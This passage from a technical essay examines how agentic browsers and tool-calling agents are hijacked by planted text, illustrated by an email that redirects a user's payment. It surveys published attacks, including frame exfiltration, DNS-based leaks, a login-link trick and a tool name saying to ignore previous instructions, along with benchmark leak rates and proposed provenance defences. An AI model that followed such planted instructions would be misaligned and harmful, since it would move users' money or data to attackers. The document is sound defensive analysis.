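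The host could then ask Ana before making any state-changing call from a session marked open-world. This rule would catch the payment to the stranger. It would also interrupt her payment to the plumber and every other state-changing call for the rest of the session, because her inbox triggered the label at the first step and nothing can clear it.

Labelling each result works for a tool that returns both public and private data, where a fixed label on the tool does not. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) presents SAMOS, a gateway that sits between clients and servers and tracks whether a session has handled public or confidential data. It was tested against an attack on GitHub's MCP server, in which an attacker posted an issue (a bug report or request) in a public repository, telling the agent to collect information from the owner's private repositories and publish it.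 Once the agent had read the public issue, SAMOS blocked its access to the private repositories. But the same tool reads files from both kinds of repository, so any single label on the tool would be wrong for one of them. Ntousakis suggests either splitting it into two tools or having it return a label with each file, as SEP-1913 would allow.

In April 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* still listed the proposal as a draft and left open whether responses should carry annotations at all. In late November, the proposal was not on the protocol's list of accepted and final proposals. That list includes two changes that removed sessions from the protocol, so a host that wanted session labels would have to keep them itself. Mozilla has code in Firefox for a simpler system, with one flag for private data and one for untrusted input. Once a tool call has set a flag, no later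 call can clear it.

### Policies that the browser enforces

Hints leave the decision to the agent host. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter arrangement for agents that operate websites by clicking and typing. The website describes its actions and policies, and a browser extension blocks any request that the chosen policies don't allow. The extension runs outside the agent, so it still applies if an attacker has taken full control of the model.

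It checks web requests because anything that changes data on a website normally has to send a request to the site's server, and those requests have stable meanings. Clicks are harder to interpret, since a click at the same point on the screen might open an email or delete it, depending on the page. Banning certain navigation commands doesn't work well either. An agent that was blocked from opening the Hacker News site directly searched for it on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

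CELLMATE works in four steps:

1. The website publishes an "agent sitemap", a file that matches its web requests to named actions. On Amazon, for example, a POST request to a certain checkout address means "PlaceOrder".
2. The website or another trusted party writes policies that allow an action, deny it or allow it under a condition, such as a maximum price.
3. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model selects the smallest set of policies that covers it. This model reads only the task and the policy descriptions, so text planted on a web page cannot influence its choice. The user then confirms the selection.
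4. The extension checks each request from the agent's browser session against those policies.

A price limit alone can be too loose. An agent allowed to spend up to $50 could place two orders of $49 each, so CELLMATE can also count requests and limit the agent to one order.

Meng and colleagues tested the policy selection on 209 shopping, travel and software development tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each chose exactly the right policies in more than 94% of tasks in every category. They scored lower on filling in details such as price limits, between 81% and 97% on 32 shopping tasks. When asked to put a sofa costing less than $300 on a wishlist, one model chose the policy for adding items to a shopping cart. These models are now about a year old, so current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

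The researchers tested the blocking on tasks from an existing benchmark in which an agent comments on or upvotes an issue on GitLab, a site for software projects. Because the benchmark's planted instructions seldom worked on recent models, the researchers wrote 12 scripts that directly carried out the attackers' goals, such as deleting a project or creating an access token, as if the attacker fully controlled the agent. CELLMATE blocked all 12. Loading a series of GitLab pages took 7.25% longer with 100 sitemap entries and 15% longer with 300, a small delay compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model.

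All 12 attacks needed actions that the policies prohibited, so the test shows that the blocking works but not how many realistic attacks it would stop. An agent with permission to comment on an issue could still post a secret in the comment. CELLMATE also doesn't track whether untrusted content influenced a request. A bank policy that capped Ana's payment at the invoice amount would let the money go to the stranger, because the planted text changed only the account number. Limiting payments to saved payees would stop this, but it would also block the first payment to any new plumber. The researchers wrote the GitLab sitemap by hand, covering 51 functions, so the test gives little evidence about whether websites would do this work themselves.

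### Where the comparison with CORP fails

The Fetch Standard specifies what a browser must do with each CORP value, and Chrome, Firefox and Safari enforce the header. Programs like curl can ignore it, but this is harmless because they don't hold the victim's cookie or run a hostile page's scripts. An agent host often has the user's credentials and puts untrusted text into the same context as her private data. A host that ignores the labels exposes the users they are meant to protect. MCP doesn't specify what a host must do with a hint, and a service cannot tell from an ordinary tool call whether the host acted on it.

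Wrong labels also do more damage in an agent than in a browser. A server that sends the wrong CORP value exposes its own data or breaks a page that embeds it. An MCP server can describe a tool as read-only and then use it to delete the user's files. It can also leave the untrusted label off a result that contains planted instructions, which may lead the agent to misuse a different service. A host can reduce this risk by accepting labels from unknown servers only when they add restrictions, and by treating unlabelled results as untrusted. Even honest services can't always tell which label is right. Ana's mail provider cannot reliably distinguish the stranger's message from the plumber's, so it would have to label both as untrusted.

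The biggest difference is that a browser can withhold more than an agent's host can. A browser can discard a response before it enters the hostile page's process, and it can show the user an image without letting the page read it. A model's context resembles that process, because anything that enters it may affect what the model does next. But Ana asked her agent to read her mail, so the host cannot discard the messages without failing at the task. Once the model has read the planted paragraph, deleting it from the context doesn't undo its effect on any plans or summaries the model has already written, so the host can only restrict the agent's later calls.

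CORP also protects the server that sets it, whereas in Ana's case her mail provider would set the useful label and the bad payment would go through her bank. With today's hints, the label reaches the agent host but not the bank.

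## Why do today's browser headers not reveal a hijacked agent?

When Ana's agent works through a web browser, the browser sends fetch metadata to her bank with every request. These headers describe the page that started the request, but not what the model had read before the request. Suppose the agent has read the stranger's planted text and sets out to pay him. It can reach the bank by clicking a button on the bank's own page, opening the bank's address directly, following a link on a hostile page, or calling the bank's API (an interface for programs) from a server with no browser. The resource isolation policy in the earlier example would accept all four requests.

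### Four routes to the bank

The table lists the values the bank should expect for Sec-Fetch-Site, Mode, Dest and User, in that order. Some come from published documents or code. The rest are inferences, because the W3C draft does not cover AI agents.

| Route | Expected values | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Submits the transfer form on the bank's page | `same-origin`, `navigate`, `document`, `?1` | These values for a person's click within one origin | The browser treats the agent's click like a person's |
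| (b) Opens the bank's address directly | `none`, `navigate`, `document`, `?1` | `none` for requests the browser starts itself; all four values for one automation tool | Chrome's agent produces the same four values |
| (c) Follows a link on a hostile page | `cross-site`, `navigate`, `document`, `?1` | `cross-site` for links to another site | The browser treats the agent's click like a person's |
| (d) Calls the API from a server | No headers | Most web crawlers send no Sec-Fetch-Site header | Agent hosts on servers don't either |

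**Route (a).** The W3C draft gives these values for a user who clicks a link between two pages of one origin, and MDN applies the same Sec-Fetch-Site values to forms. The browser works out Sec-Fetch-Site by comparing addresses, so the value doesn't depend on who clicked. Only Sec-Fetch-User is in doubt, because an agent that clicks by running a script in the page may not trigger it, but the bank's policy ignores that header.

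The older defences fail here too. The agent has the bank's real form open, with the CSRF token in a hidden field, so the browser submits the token along with the account number, and the stranger never needs to know the token. Because the request starts on the bank's own page, the browser attaches even a `Strict` SameSite cookie and sends a matching Origin header. Each of these defences tests whether the request came from the bank's page, which it did. The stranger influenced the agent earlier, when the model read his text, and his page never sent a request to the bank.

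For route (b), the agent's navigation tool in Chromium (2025), the open-source code behind Chrome, opens an address with an empty referrer (the field that normally names the previous page) and marks the request as coming from the browser, not from a page. Chromium's networking code sends `none` for browser requests that have no initiating origin. Together, these imply that the bank receives `none` whenever Chrome's agent opens its address this way.

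ZenRows' *How to Set Playwright Headers* (2024), a tutorial on a tool that lets programs control a browser, shows the headers from an automated visit. They match those in the table exactly, including the `?1` that should indicate a user's action. Chrome's agent probably sends `?1` too. In an old Chromium code review, a developer noted that the software seemed to treat any request that didn't come from a page as the result of a user's gesture.

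The bank's policy accepts `none` on the assumption that the user started the request, but here the planted text may have supplied the address. No money moves at this step if the bank never changes anything in response to GET requests. Sign-in links are a common exception to that rule. Trail of Bits put one on a web page with planted instructions and asked an agent to summarise the page. The agent opened the link and silently signed the user in to an account the attacker controlled, where she might have entered private information, believing the account was hers.

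In **route (c)**, the browser sends `cross-site`, which gives the bank a hint, but the policy has to accept such links, like the earlier one from the news site. The browser also leaves out any `Strict` cookies. The hint lasts for only one request, because once the agent clicks something on the bank's page, the next request is `same-origin` and carries all the cookies, as in route (a). If the model instead copies the address from the hostile page and opens it with the navigation tool, the browser sends `none` and the bank gets no hint.

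**Route (d).** Only browsers add fetch metadata automatically. http.dev's *Sec-Fetch-Site* lists 16 web crawlers sampled in 2026. Fourteen of them, including OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, sent no Sec-Fetch-Site header, and the other two, both run by Meta, sent it only sometimes. Crawlers collect pages and don't act for a signed-in customer, so this is only indirect evidence about agents.

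Ana's agent host would normally identify itself to the API with an access token she granted, not a browser cookie. If the bank refused every request without Fetch metadata headers, it would block every honest agent that runs on a server. It also couldn't rely on headers the host wrote itself, because the host has Ana's credentials, unlike an attacker who forges headers with curl.

### Links opened from desktop programs

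Even before browsers had agents, they had a similar problem telling where some requests came from. When a user clicks a link in a desktop mail program, the program passes the browser the address but no information about the email. In 2021, Firefox 90 labelled these requests `cross-site`. In the bug report *Firefox 90 opens urls from third-party apps with Sec-Fetch-Site*, smonsarr.junk pointed out that strict servers might refuse them. A colleague confirmed that servers running their content-editing software were blocking links from its own desktop program.

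Mozilla changed the value to `none`, which Chrome already used, reasoning that such a link resembles a typed address. One developer in the discussion disagreed because he saw no meaningful difference between clicking a link in a chat app and clicking the same link in the same message on the chat's website.

A June 2025 report by Mingi Jung, posting as grape mingijung (2025), supports him. *xdg-open bypassing SameSite=Strict* examines xdg-open, a Linux command that desktop programs use to pass addresses to the browser. Browsers treated these addresses as if the user had typed them and attached `Strict` cookies. They would have withheld the cookies if the user had clicked the same link in webmail, so the user had weaker protection when opening it from a desktop program. Šijanec (2025) repeated the test on Windows with a link in a WordPad document. Firefox and Edge both sent the `Strict` cookie,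 although both withheld it for an ordinary link from another site.

The browser lacked the information to do better. In a reply to Jung, McVittie (2025) explained that the Linux conventions for opening links provide no way to record whether an address is trusted, and that one widely available function accepts only the address. He thought browsers should handle such links cautiously by default and require programs to request the trusted treatment. The flaw's entry in a public register of vulnerabilities, Tenable's *CVE-2025-52968*, notes a dispute on similar grounds, namely that xdg-open usually cannot distinguish an address entered by a user from one supplied by untrusted content.

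Chrome's agent has the same gap, because Chromium's navigation tool takes a task number, a tab and an address, but no record of where the model found the address. McVittie's cautious default would be safer, but when Firefox tried something close to it in 2021, it blocked legitimate links.

### Tests on seven agentic browsers

These gaps matter only if a hostile page can get an agent to act on another site. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) investigated this in seven agentic browsers (those with an agent built in or added as an extension). In January and February 2026, the researchers set up test pages on two domains and gave each agent the same kinds of task. They checked whether it could read other tabs, hidden text, passwords, and a frame (one page displayed inside another) from a different origin. They also checked whether it would type into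 a form when the user asked, and whether it would do so because the page told it to.

| Agent | Reads frames from other origins | Types into a page when the user asks | Types when the page asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, in Auto Browse | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
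| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | With permission | With permission |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Four products meet the preconditions for cross-origin attacks: Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet. If the model fails to resist planted text, an attacker's page can use these agents to read another site's data or act on that site. Claude for Chrome is the most powerful because it is an extension with access to every site and can run its own JavaScript in any page or frame. Both it and Atlas in Agent Mode also read passwords that the page displayed as dots. Firefox took the most cautious approach, giving its agent only the text of the outer page, and only after the user pressed a button to summarise it.

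Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out a full data theft on Atlas in Agent Mode:

1. The user opens the attacker's page, which contains a frame from another site.
2. She asks the agent to summarise the page.
3. Planted text tells the agent to include the frame and type its summary into a form.
4. The form submits itself, and the attacker receives the contents of the frame.

The attack also worked in reverse, with a hostile frame taking data from the page around it. This version is more worrying because an advertisement could do it, whereas sites with private data mostly block the first version by preventing other sites from showing that data in a frame.

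Ana's case is closer to what Roesner and Kohlbrenner call cross-origin action forgery, in which text on one site makes the agent fill in and submit a form on another. All four products can carry out the necessary steps. The researchers demonstrated these steps on Claude for Chrome, but without a working prompt injection. Claude, Comet and Gemini had all refused to follow instructions on the test page, even when the user's own prompt told them to do what the page said. The researchers don't find this very reassuring, because they tried only a simple attack and did not set out to develop sophisticated ones.

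They reported their findings to every maker more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain a complete prompt injection attack, and Anthropic and Perplexity had not answered. It is unclear whether Firefox's makers replied. The paper lists them among those that had not, while Roesner and Kohlbrenner's web page, updated in April 2026, lists them both among those that had replied and among those that had not. The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now, but the web page only advises caution.

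Trail of Bits got planted instructions to work in several products, which it does not name because the makers declined to coordinate disclosure. Restrictions on which sites an agent could visit didn't prevent leaks. In one test, the agent could open only approved domains such as wikipedia.org, so the testers had it request an invented subdomain with the stolen data in its name. The browser had to look up that name, and anyone watching unencrypted lookups could read it. In another test, they sent a user a malicious Instagram message. When the user asked the agent to summarise her messages, it collected names and snippets from her other conversations. It could send these out through Instagram's own chat if it had a tool for using the page. Every request in that version would be `same-origin`, because the attacker's text and the victim's data are on the same site.

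### How often agents leak data between sites

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured how often planted text gets an agent to move data between origins. Their benchmark, SOPBench, pairs ten kinds of private page, such as banking and email, with five kinds of page where the data could end up, such as a Reddit thread or a Google form. Most of the pages are imitations of real websites.

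In each run, the user first asks for a harmless task on the private page that requires the agent to handle her data, which then stays in the agent's history. She then asks for a harmless task on the other page, such as replying to a comment, where an attacker has planted a request for the data. Wang and colleagues counted a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted. They wrote one kind of planted text by hand to suit each page, and produced the other with a language model that rewrote the text over several rounds while a second model scored the results.

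These are the violation rates for banking data in BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, with GPT-5.4 as the model. Each figure comes from 100 runs.

| Where the data ended up | Hand-written text | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 27% | 65% |
| Discord | 41% | 50% |
| X | 70% | 73% |
| GitHub | 78% | 88% |
| Google Forms | 100% | 100% |

Google Forms may be the worst case because the attacker owns the whole form and the user asked the agent to fill it in. On saved copies of real pages, the rates for the same browser and model ranged from 40% to 98%.

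Wang and colleagues had to run the commercial browsers by hand, so they tried each pairing only three times and used only the hand-written text. Atlas with GPT-5.5 leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 92 of 150, so Roesner and Kohlbrenner were right to doubt Comet's earlier refusal of their simple instruction. All these models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, which may resist better.

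SOPBench also tests for leaks with no attacker. In one setting, a page contained a frame from another origin, and the user asked the agent to summarise the whole page and write the summary into a text box. BrowserOS copied data out of the frame every time with all three models tested, which is unsurprising because the user had asked for a summary of everything on the page. When the agent visited two separate pages in turn and neither contained planted text, Wang and colleagues observed no violations. The leaks between pages visited in turn therefore came from the planted text rather than from carelessness.

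Fetch metadata helps the bank even less in these attacks, which take data out of the bank's site, than it did with Ana's payment. The bank receives only ordinary requests for Ana's account page. The agent later submits the stolen data in a comment or form on another site, which would receive it with `same-origin` headers.

### Limiting which sites an agent can combine

Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent's whole session. The browser would keep a list of the origins whose content the model has read:

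- If the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere.
- If it has one origin, the agent may send requests only to that origin.
- If it has several, the agent may send no requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model.

This rule requires no judgement about what the text means. It would stop the payment to the stranger, because Ana's agent could not contact the bank after reading her webmail. But it would also stop the payment to the plumber and every other task that carries information from one site to another, and it wouldn't prevent the leak through Instagram's own chat.

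Google's design for Chrome is more permissive. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes Agent Origin Sets, which limit an agent to the origins relevant to its task. Each session has a read-only set, whose pages the agent may read, and a read-writable set, where it may also click and type. The browser doesn't show the model frames from any other origin. The model that plans the agent's actions can propose a new origin, but a separate gating function, which isn't exposed to untrusted web content, must approve it. Chrome also restricts URLs that the model writes to known public ones, since an invented URL could carry private data.

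The first version tracked only the read-writable set. That may be why, about two months after Parker's post, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini in Chrome still read frames from other origins.

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action after the planner proposes it and vetoes any that don't serve the user's stated goal. To keep planted text from influencing the critic, Chrome shows it only a description of the action, not the raw web content. If the critic vetoes an action, it sends the planner the reason, and after repeated failures the planner can hand the task back to the user.

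Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that it is unclear how Chrome decides which origins are relevant, or how well that decision holds up against malicious input. Parker answers that the gating function never receives web content. However, the planner that proposes the origins does receive it, so an attacker can still influence what it proposes.

Even a perfect judgement of relevance would not protect Ana's money. She asked the agent to read her mail and pay an invoice, so her webmail and her bank both belong in the read-writable set. The critic would receive a proposal to pay a plumbing invoice, for the right amount, at the right bank. It would probably approve the payment, because the proposal matches her goal and the critic can't read the emails to check whose account number the planner has used.

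Chrome's remaining safeguard is to ask the user. According to Parker, the agent needs Ana's confirmation before it visits a listed sensitive site, such as a bank, and it tries to pause again before a payment. Ana would have to notice the wrong account number herself.

In *Future Mode Part 2*, a Google post for business customers, Berschadski (2026) adds that Chrome's history labels pages the agent has opened in the background as agent actions. Chrome can already distinguish some of the agent's visits from Ana's, but neither Parker nor Berschadski describes a way for Chrome to send this information to the bank.

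## What would a tool call have to declare, and what would the service do with it?

To treat the payment to the stranger differently, Ana's bank would need a provenance declaration, which is a list, sent with the tool call, of the sources that may have influenced the call. No deployed standard provides one. Several published proposals contain part of the idea, but most keep the information inside the agent host or send the service something less useful than a source.

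### Tracking where an agent's information came from

W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), the minutes of a November session, contains an early version of the idea. Victor Huang of Microsoft compared the problem to the one that cross-origin embedder policies address, and suggested tracking where an agent's information came from. A site could then allow or disallow the use of information from reddit.com, for example.

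Johann Hofmann, who co-chaired the session, liked the tracking but thought it might work in reverse, with a site stating that its context should not leak to another site. The two versions would stop different attacks. Huang's version could help the bank with Ana's payment, because the untrusted text takes effect at the bank. Hofmann's could help when an agent copies her bank balance into a Reddit comment, but the agent host would have to enforce it.

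Some participants doubted that websites would label their content honestly. AramZS said that a publisher who didn't want agents on its site would mark all its articles as untrusted and all its advertisements as trusted. Another participant, dveditz, noted that a browser cannot tell a legitimate site's hints from a malicious site's. A declaration can avoid part of this problem if the host records only where each text came from and the service decides which sources to trust, much as a server decides what to do with Sec-Fetch-Site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also want browser agents to keep reliable provenance records for everything they read.

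### Block's "cross-origin" tool calls

In January 2026, two security engineers at the payments company Block published a more detailed design. Carpene and Rosenzweig, in *Agent Guardrails and Controls*, treat the model as an untrusted web page, the agent host as the browser and the MCP server as the web server. The host keeps a record of the tools it has called since the user last wrote something:

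1. The user sends a prompt. The record is empty, so the host treats the model's first tool call, such as reading the mail, as a normal response to the prompt.
2. The mail comes back, possibly with planted instructions, and the host adds the mail tool to its record.
3. If the model proposes another call, the host treats it as "cross-origin" and checks whether the tools on the record may lead to that call.
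4. If they may not, the host asks the user or stops.
5. The user's next prompt resets the record.

This would catch the payment to the stranger, but also the one to the plumber, because both come after the agent reads Ana's mail. If Ana allowed payments after the mail tool is used, both would go through. The service couldn't tell them apart because the record lists only tools, and the plumber and the stranger both reached her through the mail tool.

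An attacker could try to get around the check by telling the model to wait for the user's next message, when the record is empty. Carpene and Rosenzweig therefore have the host delete all tool results from the context between the user's turns, so the agent sometimes has to repeat a call to recover details. They acknowledge that planted text could still get the model to write an instruction into its own reply, which the host keeps.

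The attacker may not need an instruction. Suppose Ana's agent reads her mail and tells her that the plumber's invoice is due, quoting the stranger's account number. Ana answers "pay it". The payment is now the first call since her last message, so the host treats it as a normal response to her prompt.

Planted text can also reach the model before any tool has run. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a weather tool whose name contains an order to ignore previous instructions and reveal the user's location. The host puts tool names and descriptions into the context at the start, so Block's record would still be empty when the model obeyed.

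Carpene and Rosenzweig list other limits. The host must be trustworthy, and ordinary code must carry out the check, because a model could be persuaded to skip it. The design doesn't protect against software flaws in the host or against a user who deliberately misuses the agent. They were still building a test version for goose, Block's agent, and promised to publish the results, good or bad.

They named their approach after cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), which lets a server specify which other origins may read its responses in a browser. They also write that CORS largely prevents request forgery today, which overstates its role. Before sending certain cross-origin requests, such as those with JSON data or unusual headers, a browser checks whether the server allows them, and this blocks forgeries that rely on such requests. But browsers send ordinary forms and image requests without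 checking first. The W3C draft on fetch metadata gives the example of an image request that reaches the server marked `cross-site` and `no-cors`. The hidden transfer form would also reach the bank, and the attack would work even though the attacker's page couldn't read the reply. Block's check is stricter than CORS in this respect, because it stops the tool call before the host sends it.

A bigger difference from fetch metadata is that Block's check runs in the agent host. Ana's bank never learns that a call was "cross-origin" and has to rely on every host to perform the check. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) also leaves the check to the client. In its design, MCP servers attach signed provenance to their results, and the client examines it just before making a critical call, such as a payment or an outgoing email.

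Checks in the host don't require the bank to change anything. But the host doesn't have all the bank's information, such as which payees Ana has paid before and whether other customers have reported the stranger's account. Among the published proposals, SEP-1913, a draft that would let MCP requests carry labels and attributions, comes closest to giving the service information about where a call came from.

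### Signals that an agent acted

Under other proposals, a service would learn that an agent was involved, but not what the agent had read. Before today's agents existed, Shekyan (2017) suggested a request header for navigations started by a program, so that websites could treat automated visits differently.

WebMCP has a signal of this kind for web forms. *Declarative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026) explains that a developer turns a form into a tool by adding a name and a description. When an agent uses the tool, the browser fills in the fields. The user then presses Submit, unless the developer has added the `toolautosubmit` attribute, which makes the browser submit the form itself. In both cases, the page's script receives a submit event whose `agentInvoked` property is true.

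Doug Parker (2026), in *Early Feedback from the Angular Team*, was surprised that the flag was true even when the user pressed the button, since he read "invoked" as "submitted". Beaufort replied that the flag shows whether the browser's agent filled in the form, and liked Parker's alternative names, `agentPopulated` and `agentParticipated`. So the flag doesn't distinguish a payment that Ana checked and submitted from one that her agent submitted alone. The flag also goes to the page's script, which would have to pass it to the bank's server.

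For email, two Google engineers have drafted a pair of headers that identify who answers for an agent. In Chuang and Gustafsson (2026), in *Agent Attribution Header Fields*, a message from Ana's agent would carry a line such as:

```
Agent-of: ana@example.com
```

A second header, `Agent-attribution`, can describe more complicated arrangements in a form meant only for machines. If one agent creates another, the new agent should inherit the responsible person's address. Recipients who use the headers must first check the sending domain's signature. Even then, the header is only a claim that an agent wrote the message and that certain people are responsible for it, and according to the draft it "does not infer any trustworthiness". The draft is experimental and expires on 21 December 2026.

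These signals could let a shop show agents a simpler page, or let someone who receives unwanted mail from an agent know whom to contact. But they cannot help with Ana's payments, because in both cases her agent fills in the form and she is the person responsible for the agent.

### Three levels of detail

A useful declaration would have to describe the agent's sources. The header below, `Agent-Provenance`, is invented for illustration. It has no `Sec-` prefix because the browser rule that protects such names doesn't apply to an agent host that calls a bank's API directly. For Model Context Protocol (MCP) calls, the same information could go in `_meta`, a field for data about the request. A finished MCP proposal already uses that field to carry identifiers for tracing a request through several systems.

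Suppose Ana's agent has fetched a dozen messages, including the plumber's invoice and the stranger's planted text. In the wanted payment, the model uses the plumber's account number. In the unwanted one, it uses the stranger's. Here is what the host might send at three levels of detail:

```
LEVEL 1: one value per call
wanted    Agent-Provenance: outside
unwanted  Agent-Provenance: outside

LEVEL 2: a list of sources (ten other senders left out)
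wanted    Agent-Provenance: user, mail:plumber.example,
                            mail:stranger.example
unwanted  Agent-Provenance: user, mail:plumber.example,
                            mail:stranger.example

LEVEL 3: a source for each argument
wanted    Agent-Provenance: amount=mail:plumber.example,
                            account=mail:plumber.example
unwanted  Agent-Provenance: amount=mail:plumber.example,
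                            account=mail:stranger.example
```

**One value per call** is closest to Sec-Fetch-Site. `user` would mean that the context contains only the words of Ana and the operator, and `outside` would mean that it contains anything else. Both payments get the same value, because the host has read the same messages in both cases. *AGATE* (2026), a defence that runs alongside the agent, draws slightly finer distinctions between material from sources the operator has declared, other material from outside the session, and text the agent wrote itself. Ana's emails would most likely fall into the second category, whoever sent them. The third category would be useful when Ana answers "pay it", because an account number in the agent's own summary wouldn't count as hers. *AGATE* states that writing something gives an agent no extra authority to act on it.

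**A list of sources** would let the bank apply a rule like Huang's, such as refusing any call influenced by a site known for planted instructions. The list has to be specific, because an entry like "Ana's webmail" would be accurate but too broad for such a rule. *PIPES* (2026), which checks the data that tools return, tells its checker to name the most specific source available and not a container such as an inbox.

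Even a specific list doesn't distinguish the two payments, because the stranger's message was in the context both times. The lists would differ only if the host had opened the plumber's message alone. Long sessions would also produce long lists, and the bank would learn who had written to Ana.

**A source for each argument** does separate them. An argument is a value in a tool call, such as the amount or the account number. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance research, calls the argument level especially important because a legitimate tool becomes unsafe when its arguments come from untrusted data. In Ana's case, the payment tool and the amount are right, and only the account number is wrong.

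The host wouldn't need to trace every argument with equal care. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes arguments that carry authority, such as a payee, from those that carry only content, such as the text of a message. Content may come from a document, but an argument that carries authority must appear in the user's request or match what the system infers the request permits. If it appears only in a planted document, the system blocks the call. A strict version of this rule could also block the payment Ana wants, because she never typed the plumber's account number.

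The host can't always tell from an argument's name whether it carries authority. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an argument called `query`, which is harmless text in a search tool but can be a command in a database tool. The bank knows what its own service's arguments do, so it would make sense for the bank to publish a list of those that need a source. When an argument carries authority but its source is ambiguous, the paper's system gives the argument a low-trust label. In the invented header, the host would write `account=unknown`.

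A source for each argument still leaves a gap. Planted text can make the model act without supplying any of the values. The stranger might write that the assistant should pay the latest invoice again, and the model would take the amount and account number from the plumber's real message. He might also name a payee whom Ana has saved at the bank. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) warns its reviewing model about this pattern, in which an agent follows an instruction it has read but attributes none of the call's values to that source. The declaration therefore needs the level 2 list as well:

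```
Agent-Provenance: amount=mail:plumber.example,
                  account=mail:stranger.example,
                  context=(user mail:plumber.example
                           mail:stranger.example ...)
```

The `context` list should also include anyone who supplied a tool description, because of attacks like the one on the weather tool.

### A policy for the bank

The browser policy had two outcomes, accept and refuse. But agents often have good reasons to act on outside content, so a bank that refused every such call would lose many wanted payments. It needs a third outcome, which is to ask the user. Here is an illustrative policy, in which the bank again stops at the first rule that matches:

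```
Before  declaration missing or unreadable:
        treat context and all arguments as "unknown"

Rule 1  the call changes nothing                    -> accept
Rule 2  context contains only "user"                -> accept
Rule 3  the call changes a password, a payment
        limit or a contact address                  -> refuse
Rule 4  the payee is saved, or account=user,
        and the amount is within the user's limit   -> accept
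Rule 5  anything else                               -> ask the user
```

Accepting a call here means only that it passes this policy. The bank's ordinary checks on credentials and fraud still apply.

| Call from Ana's agent | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Ana types the account number and amount, and the agent has read nothing else | Accept (rule 2) |
| First payment to the plumber, using the account number in his email | Ask (rule 5) |
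| Payment to the stranger, using the account number in the planted text | Ask (rule 5) |
| Next month's payment to the plumber, now a saved payee, within Ana's limit | Accept (rule 4) |
| Password reset after the agent has read a web page | Refuse (rule 3) |
| Payment to a new payee with no declaration | Ask (rule 5) |

Rule 3 is the closest to fetch metadata. Huang's slides mention a bank that offers agents a password-reset tool, which attackers on other sites could target. Emails and web pages seldom give an agent a good reason to change a password, so the bank can refuse calls prompted by them without turning away many customers. The single value from level 1 would be enough for this rule.

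Even if a tool call declares a source for every argument, the bank treats Ana's wanted and unwanted payments the same way, because both account numbers come from outside parties she has never paid. The declaration does let the bank ask her a better question. The bank can tell her that the amount came from plumber.example and the account number from stranger.example, a mismatch she might otherwise miss.

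The bank could go further and refuse any payment whose amount and account number come from different sources. This would stop the stranger's attack, but he could then send a complete fake invoice, as the criminals in Sublime Security's report did. The rule would also block an honest payment if the plumber's bookkeeper had sent the bank details from another address.

Rule 4 leaves some risk in return for fewer questions. Planted text could make the agent pay the plumber twice, and the bank would accept both payments if they were within Ana's limit. The attacker gains nothing unless he is already one of her payees. A limit on the number of payments, like CELLMATE's limit on orders, would reduce the damage.

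Rule 1, like Go's check, does not prevent data theft. If planted text gets the agent to request Ana's account balance, the bank accepts the call. Only the host or the site that receives the balance can then stop the leak.

Published designs already include something like the third outcome. Block's host asks the user when a cross-origin call isn't authorised. WebMCP's draft has a function, `requestUserInteraction()`, that lets a tool request input from the user while it runs, according to Chrome for Developers. In an example from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, a purchase tool stops with an error unless the user confirms. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation* describes another option between allowing and blocking, in which the system rewrites a content value before making the call. Rewriting can work for the text of a message, but a bank cannot sensibly correct an account number.

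It would help the host to learn what the bank requires before making the call. *SEP-1862*, a draft addition to MCP, describes an exchange that could be adapted for this. The client sends a tool's name and the arguments it intends to use, and the server returns a description of the tool for those arguments. A file tool that can delete files normally has to be labelled destructive, but the server could describe it as read-only for a request that only reads. A bank could use the same exchange to state that a payment to a new payee needs Ana's approval and a source for the account number. The draft doesn't provide for this, but it leaves room for other information, such as the permissions or cost of a particular call.

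### Calls without a declaration

At first, almost every call would arrive without a declaration. Fetch metadata offers two precedents for handling this, and neither fits well. One is the Sec-Fetch-User header, which browsers must omit when something other than a user's action triggers the request, as MDN's *Sec-Fetch-User* explains. A server can infer from a missing header that no user action triggered the request, but only if it knows that the sender is a browser that supports the header. The bank wouldn't know whether an agent host supports declarations.

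The other precedent is to accept the request, as Weichselbaum's policy does when Sec-Fetch-Site is missing, and rely on the sign-in check to stop attackers. But Ana's agent host has her credentials, so an older host that has just read the stranger's email could send a payment without a declaration and still pass that check. A draft on MCP security submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, notes that servers often assume an authorised host has vetted a call's inputs, and requires servers to treat all arguments as untrusted.

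The illustrative policy therefore treats a missing declaration as the worst possible one. If the bank were more lenient with missing declarations than with `outside` sources, a host could avoid asking its users some questions by omitting the header, and the most careful hosts would interrupt their users most often.

This strictness would cause trouble for programs that aren't agents. Ana's accounting software may pay new suppliers through the same API, using a token she granted, and it has no model that an email could mislead. Rule 5 would still interrupt it at every new supplier. The bank could exempt programs it has registered as ordinary software, much as the browser policy exempts certain endpoints, but it would then have to notice when one of them added an AI assistant.

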